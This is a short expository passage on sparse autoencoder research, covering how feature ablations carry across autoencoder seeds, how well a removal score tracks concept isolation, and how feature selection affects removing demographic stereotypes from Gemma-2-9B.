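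The random seed used to train an autoencoder may affect how it divides a concept into features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore compares removing a feature from an image model with removing its closest match in a second autoencoder, and with removing a weighted combination of the second autoencoder's features. Removing only the closest match cannot reproduce the edit if the second autoencoder has split the concept across several features.

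The removal score is only a rough guide to how well an autoencoder isolates concepts. Across 246 autoencoders, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.459 between this score and a measure that is high only when an autoencoder both reconstructs the model's activity well and has features that are easy to explain. Good reconstruction makes it more likely that the autoencoder has captured the spurious signal, and clear features make that signal easier to remove without damaging the rest. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that its training method gave higher removal scores than the standard method on Pythia-160M at every level of sparsity it tested.

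The method of selecting features can matter as much as the autoencoder. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) removed features from Gemma-2-9B to reduce demographic stereotypes while preserving the model's ability to recognise demographic groups. Selecting features by their effect on the output reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions without impairing name recognition. For stereotypes about education, the same method increased bias overall, and selecting features by their correlation with the demographic group worked better.
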